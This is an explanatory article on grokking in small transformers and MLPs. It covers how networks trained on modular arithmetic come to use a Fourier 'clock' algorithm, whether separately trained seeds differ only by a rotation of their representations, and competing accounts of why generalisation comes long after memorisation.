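# Grokking, and whether a learned algorithm can be recovered only up to a rotation of the representation space

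## What is grokking, and what does "only up to a rotation" claim?

Grokking is a delay in how some neural networks learn. Early in training, the network learns to answer almost all of its training examples correctly but does no better than chance on examples outside the training set. After many times as much training, it begins to answer the unseen examples correctly too. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) described and named the pattern in *Grokking*.

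The networks that show grokking most clearly are small and their tasks are exact, so researchers use them to test methods in mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out from a network's internals what algorithm it runs. Some researchers who compare several such networks, trained separately on the same task, report that all of them learned the same solution but represent it in different internal coordinates. On that view, an analyst can recover the learned algorithm only up to a rotation of the space in which the network represents its inputs. The phrase "only up to a rotation" covers at least three claims that need different evidence.

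### The experiment

Power and colleagues trained networks on tables of binary operations. Such a table has a row for each value of a, a column for each value of b, and in each cell the result c of combining the two. In the table for addition modulo 97, each cell holds the remainder after dividing a + b by 97. Another table combines two rearrangements of five objects by performing one and then the other. The team hid a random share of the cells, trained a network on the rest and measured how well it filled in the hidden ones. The network received each number as an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the input showed that 5 comes after 4. For such a network, multiplying the nonzero numbers modulo 97 and adding modulo 96 are the same task with different names on the rows and columns.

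The network was a small transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, with two layers and about 400,000 adjustable numbers. In the run that opens the paper, the task was division modulo 97, with half of the table's 9,312 cells in the training set. Accuracy on the training half came close to 100 per cent in fewer than 1,000 steps, where a step is one update of the adjustable numbers. Accuracy on the hidden half, the test accuracy, barely rose until about step 100,000 and caught up with training accuracy only near step 1,000,000. The test loss, which is higher when the network gives the right answer a lower probability, rose from about step 100 to about step 100,000. By that measure, the network kept getting worse on the hidden cells for tens of thousands of steps after it had fitted the training half.

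Power and colleagues chose the million-step example as an extreme case. They wanted to show how late generalisation can begin, so they switched off weight decay, which shrinks the network's adjustable numbers at every step. Most of their other runs used weight decay and a budget of 100,000 steps. On the table of rearrangements, weight decay more than halved the data the network needed, compared with most of the other training tricks they tried.

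The delay also depends on how much of the table is hidden. When the training set is large, the two accuracy curves stay fairly close together, so there is little grokking. Near the smallest training set that works at all, the wait grows steeply. For the rearrangements, with between 25 and 30 per cent of the table in training, removing 1 per cent of the data lengthened the median wait by 40 to 50 per cent. On some tables, the network never generalised. On x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, it memorised its examples but failed on the rest even with 95 per cent of the table to learn from.

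Later work has mostly used addition modulo a prime p, where the network predicts c = (a + b) mod p. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer on 30 per cent of the 12,769 pairs (a, b) for p = 113. The model fitted these pairs quickly but generalised only after around 10,000 passes through the training set. They repeated the run with five seeds, the random numbers that fix the network's starting state, and saw grokking consistently.

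When grokking happens depends heavily on the random seed. In *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking*, Mehendale and Chopra (2026) trained 30 one-layer transformers, differing only in their seeds, on addition modulo 97. Twenty-nine of them grokked. All 29 fitted their training data within 250 steps, but the onset of grokking, defined as the first step with a test accuracy of at least 95 per cent, ranged from step 6,500 to step 21,000. Grokking also occurs outside algorithmic tasks, according to the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026).

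### What is inside the network

Describing what two seeds might share requires names for a few parts of the network. Suppose a one-layer transformer receives the input "a b =". The embedding matrix turns each of the three symbols into a vector, which is a list of 128 numbers in the networks of Nanda and colleagues. This vector is the starting value of the residual stream, the running vector at each position that later parts of the network read from and add to. Attention moves information between positions, so the vector at "=" comes to depend on both a and b. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) then processes each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a simple function to each resulting number (often ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero), multiplies by a second matrix, and adds the result to the stream. Finally, the unembedding matrix converts the vector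 at "=" into one score for each possible answer, and the network's answer is the one with the highest score.

The entries of all these matrices are the weights, which change during training and are fixed afterward. The vectors the network computes from an input are the activations, which differ from input to input.

A vector of 128 activations is a point in space, and each activation is the point's coordinate along one of 128 axes. The same point has different coordinates if we choose different axes. Switching from one set of axes to another is called a change of basis, and we do it by multiplying the coordinates by an invertible matrix. A rotation is a change of basis that preserves all lengths and angles (here we count reflections as rotations too).

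Power and colleagues had already found hints of structure in these vectors. When they plotted the output weights of a network trained on modular addition in two dimensions, the numbers formed a ring, with each step around it adding 8. Nanda and colleagues later worked out the whole procedure from the weights. The network places numbers on circles and adds them by rotating.

### Three claims in one phrase

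Mehendale and Chopra also trained a set of simpler networks, MLPs without attention, and concluded that each seed implements "the same task-relevant representation in a different orientation". McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, a preprint by an independent researcher on transformers trained to track brackets and to predict ordinary text, puts the thesis more strongly: separately trained transformers compute the same function, and their internal coordinates differ by what is in effect a random rotation. Statements of this kind run together the following:

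- **The symmetry claim.** Certain changes to a network's weights, rotations of the residual stream among them, leave its output exactly the same for every input.
- **The alignment claim.** Given two networks trained from different seeds, some rotation carries the activations of one onto those of the other.
- **The same-algorithm claim.** The two networks run one algorithm and differ only in the coordinates in which they write it down.

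A two-dimensional example is enough to distinguish them. Suppose the task is addition modulo 5 and the residual stream has only two coordinates, so each activation is a point on a plane. Once the network has combined a and b, the activation has five possible positions, one for each answer. Suppose these are the corners of a regular pentagon, in the order 0, 1, 2, 3, 4. The unembedding consists of five arrows from the centre, one to each corner. An answer's score is the dot product of its arrow with the activation, which is the product of their horizontal coordinates plus the product of their vertical ones. The arrow that points at the activation gets the highest score, so the network answers correctly.

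If the pentagon turns about its centre and the arrows turn by the same angle, no score changes. For example, a dot at (2, 1) and an arrow (1, 3) give 2 × 1 + 1 × 3 = 5. After a quarter turn they are (−1, 2) and (−3, 1), and the score is still 3 + 2 = 5. *Teacher Supervision over Representation Equivalence Classes* (2026) gives the general identity. If h is the activation (as a row of numbers), W the matrix that reads it and Q a rotation with transpose Qᵀ, then (hQ)(QᵀW) = hW, because QQᵀ is the identity matrix. In a complete transformer, every matrix that writes to the residual stream has to turn as well, and *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) proves that a language model rotated in this way gives the same outputs.

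The symmetry also holds in a trained language model. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, multiplied a random rotation into the model's matrices and found that its test loss changed far less than it does between seeds. Rotating the MLP's hidden activations, however, would generally change its output, because ReLU acts on each coordinate separately. But for the residual stream, the symmetry follows from algebra, so checking it doesn't require training a second network.

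This is also why the algebra cannot establish the alignment claim. It describes copies made from a single network and doesn't predict where another training run will end up. Suppose a second seed produces a stretched version of the drawing, with every horizontal coordinate of the dots doubled and every horizontal coordinate of the arrows halved. The factors cancel, so the stretched network gives exactly the same scores as the original on every input. But its pentagon is no longer regular, and no rotation can make it so. The architecture used by Nanda and colleagues allows such a solution because their transformer has no normalisation layer, which would rescale the residual stream and so tie the network to a particular measure of length. Training may avoid stretched solutions anyway, but that has to be checked empirically.

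Researchers usually look for a rotation between two networks' representations with Procrustes alignment. They feed the same inputs to both networks, record the activations, and use least squares to find the rotation that brings one set of activations closest to the other. They can then check the fit by measuring the remaining distance between the two sets. A more demanding test is to feed one network's rotated activations into the other's output layer and count the correct answers.

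Even a perfect fit would not show that two networks use the same algorithm. Suppose one network uses only a look-up table, with a separate entry for each of the 25 pairs (a, b) that puts the dot on the correct corner of the pentagon. Another puts a on the circle and turns it by an angle that depends on b. When the answer is ready, their activations are identical, so any alignment test on those activations will give a perfect score. The test compares only results, and very different procedures can produce the same result. To tell the networks apart, one would have to trace the earlier computation, or disrupt part of it and see whether both networks fail in the same way.

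McCann's data give some reason to take this gap seriously. After aligning retrained copies of a small bracket-tracking network with the original, McCann used the original to predict how much removing a single component would damage each copy. The correlation between predicted and measured damage was between 0.52 and 0.69, well below the threshold of 0.99 set in advance. We would not expect this from networks known to be identical up to coordinates, though the copies may divide the work differently among their parts, or the alignment may simply have been poor.

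The implication also fails in the other direction. If the pentagon's corners are relabelled 0, 3, 1, 4, 2 in order, adding 1 moves the dot by 144 degrees instead of 72. Addition is still turning, and most people would say that this network and the original run the same algorithm with a different step. But 0 and 1 were neighbours and are now a diagonal apart. Since rotations preserve distances, no rotation can carry one labelled pentagon onto the other. Stretching does not help either. Something like this happens in practice. In *Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores*, Schiffman (2026) trained three networks on addition modulo 53, and all three added by turning, but with different sets of step sizes. Whether they share an algorithm depends on whether the choice of steps counts as part of it, which the meaning of "algorithm" leaves open.

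Even the symmetry claim alone rules out reading a network's algorithm from individual coordinates of the residual stream, because a pattern in the seventeenth coordinate disappears in a rotated copy that behaves identically. Quantities that the rotation leaves unchanged can still be interpreted. Nanda and colleagues, for example, studied the product of the MLP's output matrix and the unembedding, which doesn't depend on the residual stream's coordinates because Q cancels as it did above. Comparing two seeds is harder because separately trained networks have no common frame of reference. According to *Beyond Coordinate Gauge* (2026), a direct comparison is ill-defined until both are in one coordinate system. If the alignment claim holds, a single fitted matrix can put them in one, and directions found in one network can be looked for in the other. But only the same-algorithm claim would justify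 treating an explanation of one seed as an explanation of how networks of this kind solve the task. Without it, even a correct explanation may apply only to one training run.

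## What algorithm does a small transformer learn for modular addition?

The one-layer transformer that Nanda and colleagues trained on addition modulo 113 represents each number as an angle, adds the two angles, and gives the highest score to the answer whose angle matches the total. It does this on five circles at once, while the pentagon in the earlier example used only one.

The network's attention layer has four heads, each of which sets how much it copies from the positions of a and b to the position of "=". Its MLP has 512 hidden neurons. The team trained the network for 40,000 passes through the training set with strong weight decay.

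### Numbers as angles

The numbers 0 to 112 can be placed on a circle using a frequency k, a whole number from 1 to 56. The number a goes at the angle wa, where w = 2πk/113 and 2π is a full turn, so its coordinates are cos(wa) and sin(wa). Each step from a to a + 1 moves the point by k/113 of a turn. After 113 steps the point has gone around exactly k times and is back where it started, which matches the wrap-around in addition modulo 113. Frequencies above 56 are redundant, because k and 113 − k trace the same circle in opposite directions.

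The trained network relied on five of the 56 available frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52), which Nanda and colleagues call its key frequencies. For each number, the embedding supplies a cosine and a sine at each key frequency. These ten useful quantities are mixed across the 128 coordinates of the residual stream.

After the embedding, the network has the cosine and sine of wa and of wb, but it needs those of w(a + b). Two identities from school trigonometry connect them:

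cos w(a + b) = cos wa · cos wb − sin wa · sin wb

sin w(a + b) = sin wa · cos wb + cos wa · sin wb

The right-hand sides multiply a function of a by a function of b. A matrix with fixed entries can only form weighted sums of its inputs, so these products have to come from the attention layer or the MLP's nonlinearity.

Attention can form a product because it multiplies what it copies by how much it copies, and both can depend on the inputs. Suppose a head gives the position of a the weight ½ + d and the position of b the weight ½ − d, where d = α(cos wa − cos wb) for some constant α. If it copies the cosine of each number, it delivers

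(½ + d) cos wa + (½ − d) cos wb = ½(cos wa + cos wb) + α(cos wa − cos wb)².

Expanding the square produces the term −2α · cos wa · cos wb, which contains one of the products used in the identities. The model's actual attention heads follow this pattern closely, with a sine term added to d. The formula accounts for 97.9 to 99.1 per cent of the variation in their attention weights.

Only two of the four heads, one at frequency 35 and one at 52, seem to use attention for this purpose. The other two track frequency 42 with opposite signs and copy nearly the same thing. Their variations cancel, leaving a stronger copy of the embedding at all five key frequencies. Nanda and colleagues suspect that weight decay keeps the embedding small and that these heads compensate. If so, the MLP must form most of the products at the other three frequencies. For 433 of the 512 neurons, a quadratic expression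 in the sines and cosines of one frequency accounts for more than 85 per cent of the variation in activation. This describes what the neurons compute but doesn't show how the weights produce it. In a later comment on *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking*, the 2022 blog post that preceded the paper, Nanda conceded that "even this model has some details we didn't fully understand".

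The last step needs no new products between inputs. For each candidate answer c, the network computes

cos w(a + b − c) = cos w(a + b) · cos wc + sin w(a + b) · sin wc.

Since c is fixed for each output, the weights can store cos wc and sin wc as constants. The resulting cosine is largest, at 1, when c equals a + b modulo 113. The network multiplies the cosine for each key frequency by its own positive weight and adds the products to get the score, or logit, for c. Nanda and colleagues named this procedure Fourier multiplication. Later papers call it the Clock, according to *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), and differ on how many networks use it.

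### Seven numbers by hand

The arithmetic is short enough to follow with p = 7, a = 3 and b = 5. The right answer is 1, since 3 + 5 = 8. At frequency 1 each step is a seventh of a turn, about 51.4 degrees, and the embedding gives:

- for a = 3, cosine −0.901 and sine 0.434;
- for b = 5, cosine −0.223 and sine −0.975.

The first identity gives (−0.901)(−0.223) − (0.434)(−0.975) = 0.623, and the second gives (0.434)(−0.223) + (−0.901)(−0.975) = 0.782. These are the cosine and sine of a single step, which is the angle for 1. The network scores a candidate c by multiplying 0.623 by the cosine of c's angle and 0.782 by its sine, then adding the products. The table shows the scores at frequency 1, at frequency 2, and summed across frequencies.

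| Candidate c | Frequency 1 | Frequency 2 | Frequencies 1 and 2 | Frequencies 1, 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (correct) | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 0 and 2 | 0.623 | −0.223 | 0.401 | −0.5 |
| 3 and 6 | −0.223 | −0.901 | −1.123 | −0.5 |
| 4 and 5 | −0.901 | 0.623 | −0.277 | −0.5 |

One frequency is enough to give the right answer the highest score, but its neighbours score nearly as high. The margin matters because the network turns scores into probabilities by taking exponentials, and training favours a high probability for the right answer. With frequency 1 alone, the right answer is only about 1.5 times as probable as either neighbour. With frequency 2 added, it is about five times as probable. Both waves peak at the right answer but are near their peaks at different wrong answers, so their sum has a higher peak and is flatter elsewhere.

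A single frequency does much worse modulo 113. The points are so close together that, at any frequency, two wrong answers score 0.998 against 1 for the right one. At frequency 14, these are the answers that are off by 8. At frequency 35, the same answers score −0.990, so adding that wave rules them out. With all five key frequencies weighted equally, the right answer scores 5 and no wrong answer scores above about 2.6. A network with a single frequency could also widen its margin by scaling up its weights, but matching that margin would take a wave about 1,500 times as tall, and weight decay penalizes large weights.

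### What the weights and activations show

Nanda and colleagues offer several kinds of evidence that the trained network works this way, one of which is that its parts are periodic. They treated each of the 128 columns of embedding values as a list of 113 numbers, one for each possible input, and broke it into waves with a discrete Fourier transform. Any such list can be written exactly as a constant plus waves at the 56 frequencies, so the evidence is how few frequencies the embedding needed. It had a non-negligible component at only six, and later parts of the network appeared to use just five of them. The attention patterns and the neurons the team plotted were also periodic. When the team broke the final scores into waves in both a and b, the only large components were 20 products of sines and cosines, four at each of the five key frequencies.

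Periodicity alone leaves open what the network does with the waves, so they also compared its parts with the formula. The route from neurons to scores is a matrix with 113 rows and 512 columns. If the formula is right, this matrix should have only ten directions that matter, a cosine and a sine for each key frequency. An approximation built from those ten leaves a remainder below 0.55 per cent of the matrix's size. (This treats the path that bypasses the MLP as unimportant. Removing that path left accuracy unchanged, although it raised the loss from a very low starting point.)

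The identity for cos w(a + b) requires the product of cosines and the product of sines to have equal and opposite coefficients. At frequency 14, the measured coefficients in the MLP's output were 44.6 and −43.6. In each of the ten directions, the single predicted wave accounted for 93.2 to 98.2 per cent of the variation. A weighted sum of the five cosines accounted for 95 per cent of the variation in the final scores. The remaining 5 per cent appears to be noise, because replacing the network's scores with the fitted formula lowered the test loss from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 4.7 × 10⁻⁸.

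Good fits can still miss what matters for behaviour, so the researchers turned to ablation, which means removing or replacing part of a computation and measuring the damage. They reported the following:

- Removing any one key frequency from the scores raised the loss substantially, while removing any other frequency did no harm.
- Removing everything except the key frequencies cut the loss by 70 per cent.
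- Replacing the 433 well-fitted neurons with their quadratic formulas raised the loss by 3 per cent and left accuracy unchanged.
- Keeping only the ten predicted directions of the MLP's output halved the loss. Removing those ten directions raised it to 5.27, which is worse than guessing evenly among 113 answers (4.73).

These results are hard to reconcile with a perfect look-up table. A table that gave the right answer a high score and all the others the same low score would have waves of equal size at all 56 frequencies. Removing five of them would reduce the right answer's lead but still leave it large. The trained network's performance, by contrast, depends almost entirely on the five frequencies.

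Four more seeds gave similar results with other key frequencies, three or four in each network. One network used 2, 9, 19 and 31, and another used 40, 44 and 53. Removing the key frequencies reduced all four networks' performance to below chance, and removing everything else improved it. The team also found variants of the algorithm in two-layer networks and for other primes, though the fit was sometimes looser. In a network trained on 80 per cent of the pairs, two key frequencies explained only 64 per cent of the variation in the scores. Networks trained with dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, didn't have embeddings concentrated on a few frequencies. The claim that generalising networks of this type use "some variation" of the algorithm is well supported, but the clearest results come mostly from networks trained with weight decay.

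### Following the algorithm through training

Knowing the final algorithm lets researchers look for it in the partly trained network. Nanda and colleagues used the key frequencies of the finished network to define two measures.

**Restricted loss** is the loss when the scores keep only a constant and the waves at the key frequencies. It falls when the part of the network that adds by rotation can answer correctly on its own.

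**Excluded loss** is the loss on the training examples after removing only the key frequencies from the scores. A memorised answer should be spread over many frequencies, so removing a few should do little damage. If the excluded loss rises, the network has come to depend on the key frequencies even for examples it has already memorised.

Plotted over training, the two measures split the run into three phases.

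*Memorisation* lasted for about the first 1,400 passes. The training loss and the excluded loss fell together, while the test loss and the restricted loss stayed high. The network was fitting the training examples without using the frequencies it would rely on later.

*Circuit formation* lasted until about pass 9,400. Neither the training loss nor the test loss changed much, but the excluded loss rose, the restricted loss began to fall, and the sum of the squared weights shrank. On the training data, the network was gradually switching from memorised answers to the trigonometric procedure.

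The *cleanup* phase followed and lasted until about pass 14,000. The test loss dropped suddenly, the weights shrank faster, and the embedding and the mapping from neurons to scores became much more concentrated on a few frequencies. The model had largely learned the procedure before this phase, but test accuracy had stayed low because remnants of the memorised solution interfered with the scores on unseen pairs. Test accuracy rose as weight decay removed those remnants.

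The same order of events appeared in the other four seeds. All five had finished memorising by about pass 1,400, but the later phases came at different times. The sudden jump in test accuracy therefore comes at the end of a gradual change. The two measures could not have predicted when the jump would happen, because computing them requires the key frequencies of the finished network. The researchers mention a version that tries all 56 frequencies and takes the largest excluded loss, but they had no threshold for telling when generalisation was about to start. The phases also do not explain why weight decay should favour one solution over the other. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) addresses that question by separating the trigonometric part of the scores from the rest.

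### Building the solution by hand

If the algorithm is as simple as the formulas suggest, it should be possible to write down weights that carry it out, without any training. Gromov (2023), in *Grokking modular arithmetic*, did this for a network with no attention: one hidden layer whose units square their input. The recipe gives each hidden unit a frequency k, so that w = 2πk/p, and three phases, which are fixed offsets to an angle. Its weights are then

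- cos(wa + φ₁) for the first number,
- cos(wb + φ₂) for the second number,
- cos(wc + φ₃) for the output that stands for c.

Write A, B and C for the three angles in brackets. The unit computes (cos A + cos B)², which contains 2 cos A cos B, and this equals cos(A + B) + cos(A − B). The output weight multiplies that by cos C, and one of the resulting terms is ½ cos(A + B − C), or

½ cos(w(a + b − c) + φ₁ + φ₂ − φ₃).

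This is the score from the worked example except for the leftover phases, which Gromov removes by setting φ₃ = φ₁ + φ₂ in every unit. The wanted terms from all the units then peak together at the right answer. The other terms, such as the one with a − b, keep phases that vary randomly from unit to unit, so they nearly cancel over many units. When all frequencies are equally strong, the wanted terms add up to the same score for every wrong answer, as in the last column of the table above.

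The construction is approximate, and the unwanted terms cancel well only when the network is wide. Gromov then trained networks of the same shape on addition modulo 97. Their weights were also periodic, and φ₁ + φ₂ − φ₃ clustered around zero. The trained networks reached perfect accuracy at smaller widths than the construction did, which makes sense because an optimiser can tune the phases so that the unwanted terms cancel better than they do with random phases.

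Gromov's network shows that the trigonometric method is enough for modular addition, and that training can find it in a very simple network even without weight decay. This isn't direct evidence about the transformer, because Gromov's network, when wide enough, uses every frequency several times, and its squaring units supply the products that a transformer has to build from attention and ReLU. Gromov found by testing, but did not prove, that the same weights also reach full accuracy with ReLU units in a wider network.

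The recipe also works for adding f(a) and g(b) modulo p, for any two functions f and g, if we place a at the angle for f(a) and b at the angle for g(b). One example is a² + b² modulo p. Gromov trained a network successfully on modular multiplication, but found no formula for its weights.

### Beyond addition

Furuta, Minegishi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers*, tested how far the Fourier account extends to other operations. They trained one-layer transformers on a wide range of operations modulo 97, with three seeds per operation and up to 300,000 steps. Whether a network grokked depended heavily on the operation and on the fraction of all input pairs used for training. For networks that failed to grok, the results table gives the best test accuracy.

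| Operation | 30% of pairs in training | 70% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| a + b, a − b, a · b | groks | groks | groks |
| a² + b² | groks | groks | groks |
| (a + b)² | groks | groks | groks |
| 2a + b | 3.1% | groks | groks |
| a² + ab + b² | 34% | 74% | groks |
| a³ + ab² + b | 4.0% | 13% | 18% |

Furuta and colleagues distinguish polynomials by whether they can be built from powers of a + b or a − b. The transformer usually grokked those that can, as well as sums of powers, but for most polynomials that mix a and b in other ways it needed far more data or never generalised. The contrast between (a + b)² and a² + ab + b² fits this pattern, even though the two differ only by ab. But a simple solution doesn't guarantee grokking. Gromov's recipe handles 2a + b as easily as a + b, yet the transformer failed on 2a + b with 30 per cent of the pairs and needed 50 per cent.

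The account may also not carry over unchanged to subtraction. The subtraction network's embeddings concentrated on a few frequencies, as one would expect if it treated a − b as addition with one angle reversed, but the network also used something outside the frequencies that looked important. Keeping only the key frequencies in the scores raised its loss from about 10⁻⁷ to 0.71, while the same operation lowered the loss for addition. The embedding also does not have to contain the waves. Networks grokked addition, subtraction and multiplication even when the researchers froze the embedding at random values, and a similar Fourier pattern appeared in the unembedding.

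Multiplication looked the most different. Its embedding spectrum was spread over all the frequencies, with no small set dominating. Furuta and colleagues concluded that multiplication uses all of them, but didn't claim to have found its algorithm. Another of their experiments suggested a closer relationship with addition. They froze the attention and MLP of a network that had grokked addition and trained only a new embedding and unembedding on multiplication. The network learned the task, and the transfer also worked from multiplication to addition. Keeping the embedding from one task and retraining the rest on the other hindered learning. One would expect these results if the attention and MLP do much the same thing in both tasks and only the mapping of numbers into and out of them differs.

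### Choosing where to look

*The Discrete-Log Clock* (Nguyen, 2026), a single-author workshop paper, offers an explanation for the crowded spectrum. Multiplying nonzero numbers modulo a prime is the same as addition once the numbers are relabeled, as the first experiments on grokking already made clear. Modulo 7, for instance, the powers of 3, starting from 3⁰, are 1, 3, 2, 6, 4, 5 before they repeat. Every nonzero number is therefore 3 raised to some exponent from 0 to 5, called its discrete logarithm, and multiplying two numbers means adding their exponents modulo 6. For example, 2 × 6 is 3² × 3³ = 3⁵, which is 5 modulo 7.

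Nguyen trained a transformer on multiplication modulo 113, making it the same size as Nanda and colleagues' network. Nguyen then took the Fourier transform of its embedding twice with the same weights, first with the rows in the usual order, 1 to 112, and then with the rows sorted by discrete logarithm. In the usual order, no frequency stood out and none of the 512 neurons was tuned to a single frequency. In the discrete logarithm order, the embedding had four key frequencies and 496 neurons were tuned to one frequency each. The Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all frequencies are equally strong and approaches 1 when a few dominate, rose from 0.07 to 0.58.

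A wave in the exponent looks like noise when the numbers are listed in their usual order, so the earlier finding that multiplication needs all frequencies was measured correctly but misleading about the algorithm. Nguyen's evidence is periodicity and the fit to neurons, without the ablations that support the account of addition. In follow-up runs, the mechanism appeared in about 80 per cent of seeds, and the rest are unexplained. The comparison between the usual order and the order by exponent is still convincing, because the network is the same in both.

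The account of addition depends on a similar choice. To take a Fourier transform over the inputs, Nanda and colleagues had to put the 113 symbols in order and assume that waves along that order were the right thing to measure. The order came from the researchers, since the network received only arbitrary symbols. (The choice concerns the names of the inputs and not the coordinates of the residual stream. The strength of each frequency, summed over all 128 coordinates, stays the same when the stream rotates, for reasons that the algebra of these rotations makes plain.)

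Nanda and colleagues had good reason to choose the Fourier basis. Power and colleagues had already seen the numbers form a ring, and Tom Lieberum, one of Nanda's co-authors, noticed periodic patterns inside the network early in the project. The ablations then supported this choice, though they could have contradicted it. A good result in the chosen basis is therefore strong evidence that the network uses it, but a bad result is much weaker evidence, because the network may be using a simple algorithm that shows up only in another basis, as it did for multiplication. Someone who had the same trained network but didn't know which number each of its 113 symbols stood for would have to find the right order before making any of these measurements. Reordering the inputs may not help with tasks that aren't equivalent to addition. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) describes Fourier transforms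 of this kind as "specific to the modular addition task" and replaces them with a more general set of tools.

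## Why does the algorithm appear so long after memorisation?

After a network answers every training example correctly, its weights keep changing because the training loss is still slightly above zero. In runs that use weight decay, the decay also keeps shrinking the weights. To explain grokking, one has to show which of these effects moves the network from memorised answers to the algorithm, and why that takes thousands of steps.

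### Explanations from before 2025

In 2023 Liu, Michaud and Tegmark proposed in *Omnigrok* that the size of the weights determines the delay. Size is usually measured by the weight norm, the square root of the sum of the squared weights. They argued that a network can fit its training examples at almost any large norm but generalises only within a range of smaller ones. A network that starts with large weights therefore fits its examples first and generalises later, when weight decay has reduced the norm. They tested this by changing the norm directly. A network trained to read handwritten digits normally generalises without delay, but it grokked when they enlarged its initial weights. When they held a transformer's norm at a small value throughout training, it learned modular addition with hardly any delay.

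Later measurements also show that the weight norm usually falls before the network generalises. Kataria (2026), in *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition*, tracked the norm in 20 MLPs trained on modular arithmetic. In all 14 runs with a clear delay, the norm was lower when the network generalised than when it finished memorising, with a median of 0.42 times the earlier value. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) reports that five configurations of the same width grokked at nearly the same average weight size, although networks with GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU, reached that size 6.9 times as fast as those with ReLU.

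However, shrinkage alone is too fast to explain the delay. In Mehendale and Chopra's transformers, weight decay multiplies every weight by 0.999 at each step, which by itself would shrink the initial weights to 2 per cent of their size by step 4,000. No run grokked before step 6,500, and one took until step 21,000. By then the weights are ones that the training loss has built up and keeps restoring, so we need to explain why those weights change so slowly.

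In *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, Varma, Shah and colleagues asked why weight decay should favour the algorithm. They defined a solution's efficiency as the size of the lead it gives the right answer for a given weight norm. To keep the same lead, a memorising solution needs a larger norm for every extra training example, while a solution that computes the sum needs the same norm however many examples there are. Above some critical number of examples, the algorithm is more efficient, and weight decay gradually moves the network over to it. The algorithm appears late because gradient descent learns it more slowly than the memorising solution.

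This account predicts, surprisingly, that a network that has already grokked should go back to memorising if training continues on fewer examples than the critical number. When Varma and colleagues tried this, test accuracy collapsed. Their account also fits the steep rise in waiting times that Power and colleagues saw near the smallest workable training set, where the two solutions need weights of almost the same size.

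Kumar and colleagues proposed an explanation in 2024 that does not depend on weight decay. Under some starting conditions, a network can fit its training examples through tiny changes to its weights, so its internal features stay almost as random as they were at the start. Theorists call this lazy training. In rich training, the features change to suit the task. On this view, grokking is a lazy fit followed by slow feature learning. They trained a two-layer network without weight decay on a polynomial regression problem and varied a number that scales the network's output. Raising it made training lazier and lengthened the delay, and lowering it removed the delay.

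The three accounts are partly compatible. According to Mehendale and Chopra, Lyu and colleagues proved in 2024 that a broad class of networks with large initial weights and small weight decay behaves lazily early on and later approaches the solution with the largest margin for its norm. The margin is the gap between the right answer's score and the highest score of any wrong answer. So weight decay could end the lazy phase, and efficiency could determine which solution the network approaches next.

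### Sliding along the solutions that fit

*The Geometry of Grokking* (Musat, 2025) uses a model with only two weights, x and y, and the loss (y − x²)² to illustrate why the later change is slow. The loss is zero everywhere on the parabola y = x², so the model has infinitely many perfect solutions. The gradient of the loss is 2(y − x²) times the vector (−2x, 1). Close to the parabola, this points straight across the curve, so the loss can pull the model onto the parabola but can't move it along the curve.

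Weight decay can move the model along the curve, because it pulls every point towards the origin and part of that pull runs along the curve. At the point (1, 1), for example, the pull is ω times (−1, −1), where ω is the strength of the weight decay. A component of about 1.34ω acts along the curve, towards the origin. The other component, about 0.45ω, pushes the model off the curve, and the loss pushes it back. The model therefore slides down to (0, 0), the perfect solution with the smallest norm, at a speed proportional to ω.

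Musat proved more generally that, when the learning rate and weight decay are both very small, gradient descent after memorisation reduces the weight norm while staying on the set of zero-loss solutions. This removes the difficulty with simple shrinkage, because the training loss counteracts most of the weight decay. Explaining why the solution with the smallest norm should be the one that generalises still requires an argument like that of Varma and colleagues.

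Other analyses derive the same slow timescale in different ways. *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (2026) describes a 2025 analysis by Boursier and colleagues in which the weights first settle where the loss can hardly improve, then drift over a time proportional to 1/ω. Kim (2026), in *Grokking on the Weight-Decay Clock*, solved the late phase exactly for linear models. In these models, the weights can change in some directions without affecting any training prediction, so only weight decay acts in those directions. When weight decay is weak, the delay scales as (1 − β)/(ηω), where η is the learning rate and β is the momentum, the share of each update that carries over to the next. The delays Kim measured in modular addition also followed this scaling.

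*First-Passage Prediction of Grokking Delay* (2026) tested the idea by intervening in networks trained on modular addition with AdamW, the optimiser that most of these studies use. It reports that all three ordinary runs grokked, but none of the six runs with a frozen weight norm or weight decay did. In *Omnigrok*, fixing the norm had removed the delay. The two results are compatible if the effect depends on the size of the fixed norm. A network held at a small norm would start near the solutions that generalise, while one held at a large norm couldn't reach them. The 2026 study also fitted its formula for the delay to a single setting and then predicted 26 other runs, whose delays differed by a factor of up to 41, with an average error of 17.7 per cent.

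### Grokking without weight decay

Networks can grok without weight decay, as one did in the million-step run that opens Power and colleagues' paper, but many fail to. *The Lifecycle of the Spectral Edge* (Xu, 2026) reports that all 24 runs with weight decay, across four families of tasks, grokked, while none of the 24 runs without it did.

Rounding in computer arithmetic explains part of the delay. A network that already gets every training example right can lower its cross-entropy, the usual loss for these tasks, by making all its scores larger. Softmax turns these scores into probabilities using exponentials, and ordinary 32-bit arithmetic keeps only about seven significant digits. Once the right answer's score exceeds every other score by about 17, the other exponentials are so small that rounding removes them when the computer adds them to the largest one. The computed loss is then exactly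 zero, and learning stalls.

Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025), in *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, call this softmax collapse. They replaced the exponential with a function that grows more slowly, and both MLPs and transformers then grokked on the standard tasks without weight decay or any other regularisation. More precise arithmetic also helped, up to a point. In their runs without weight decay, networks generalised without the usual rapid fall in the norm, so a falling norm can't be a requirement. Softmax collapse explains why some networks never grok, but not why the others take so long. It also suggests that weight decay helps in a second way, by keeping the scores small enough for learning to continue.

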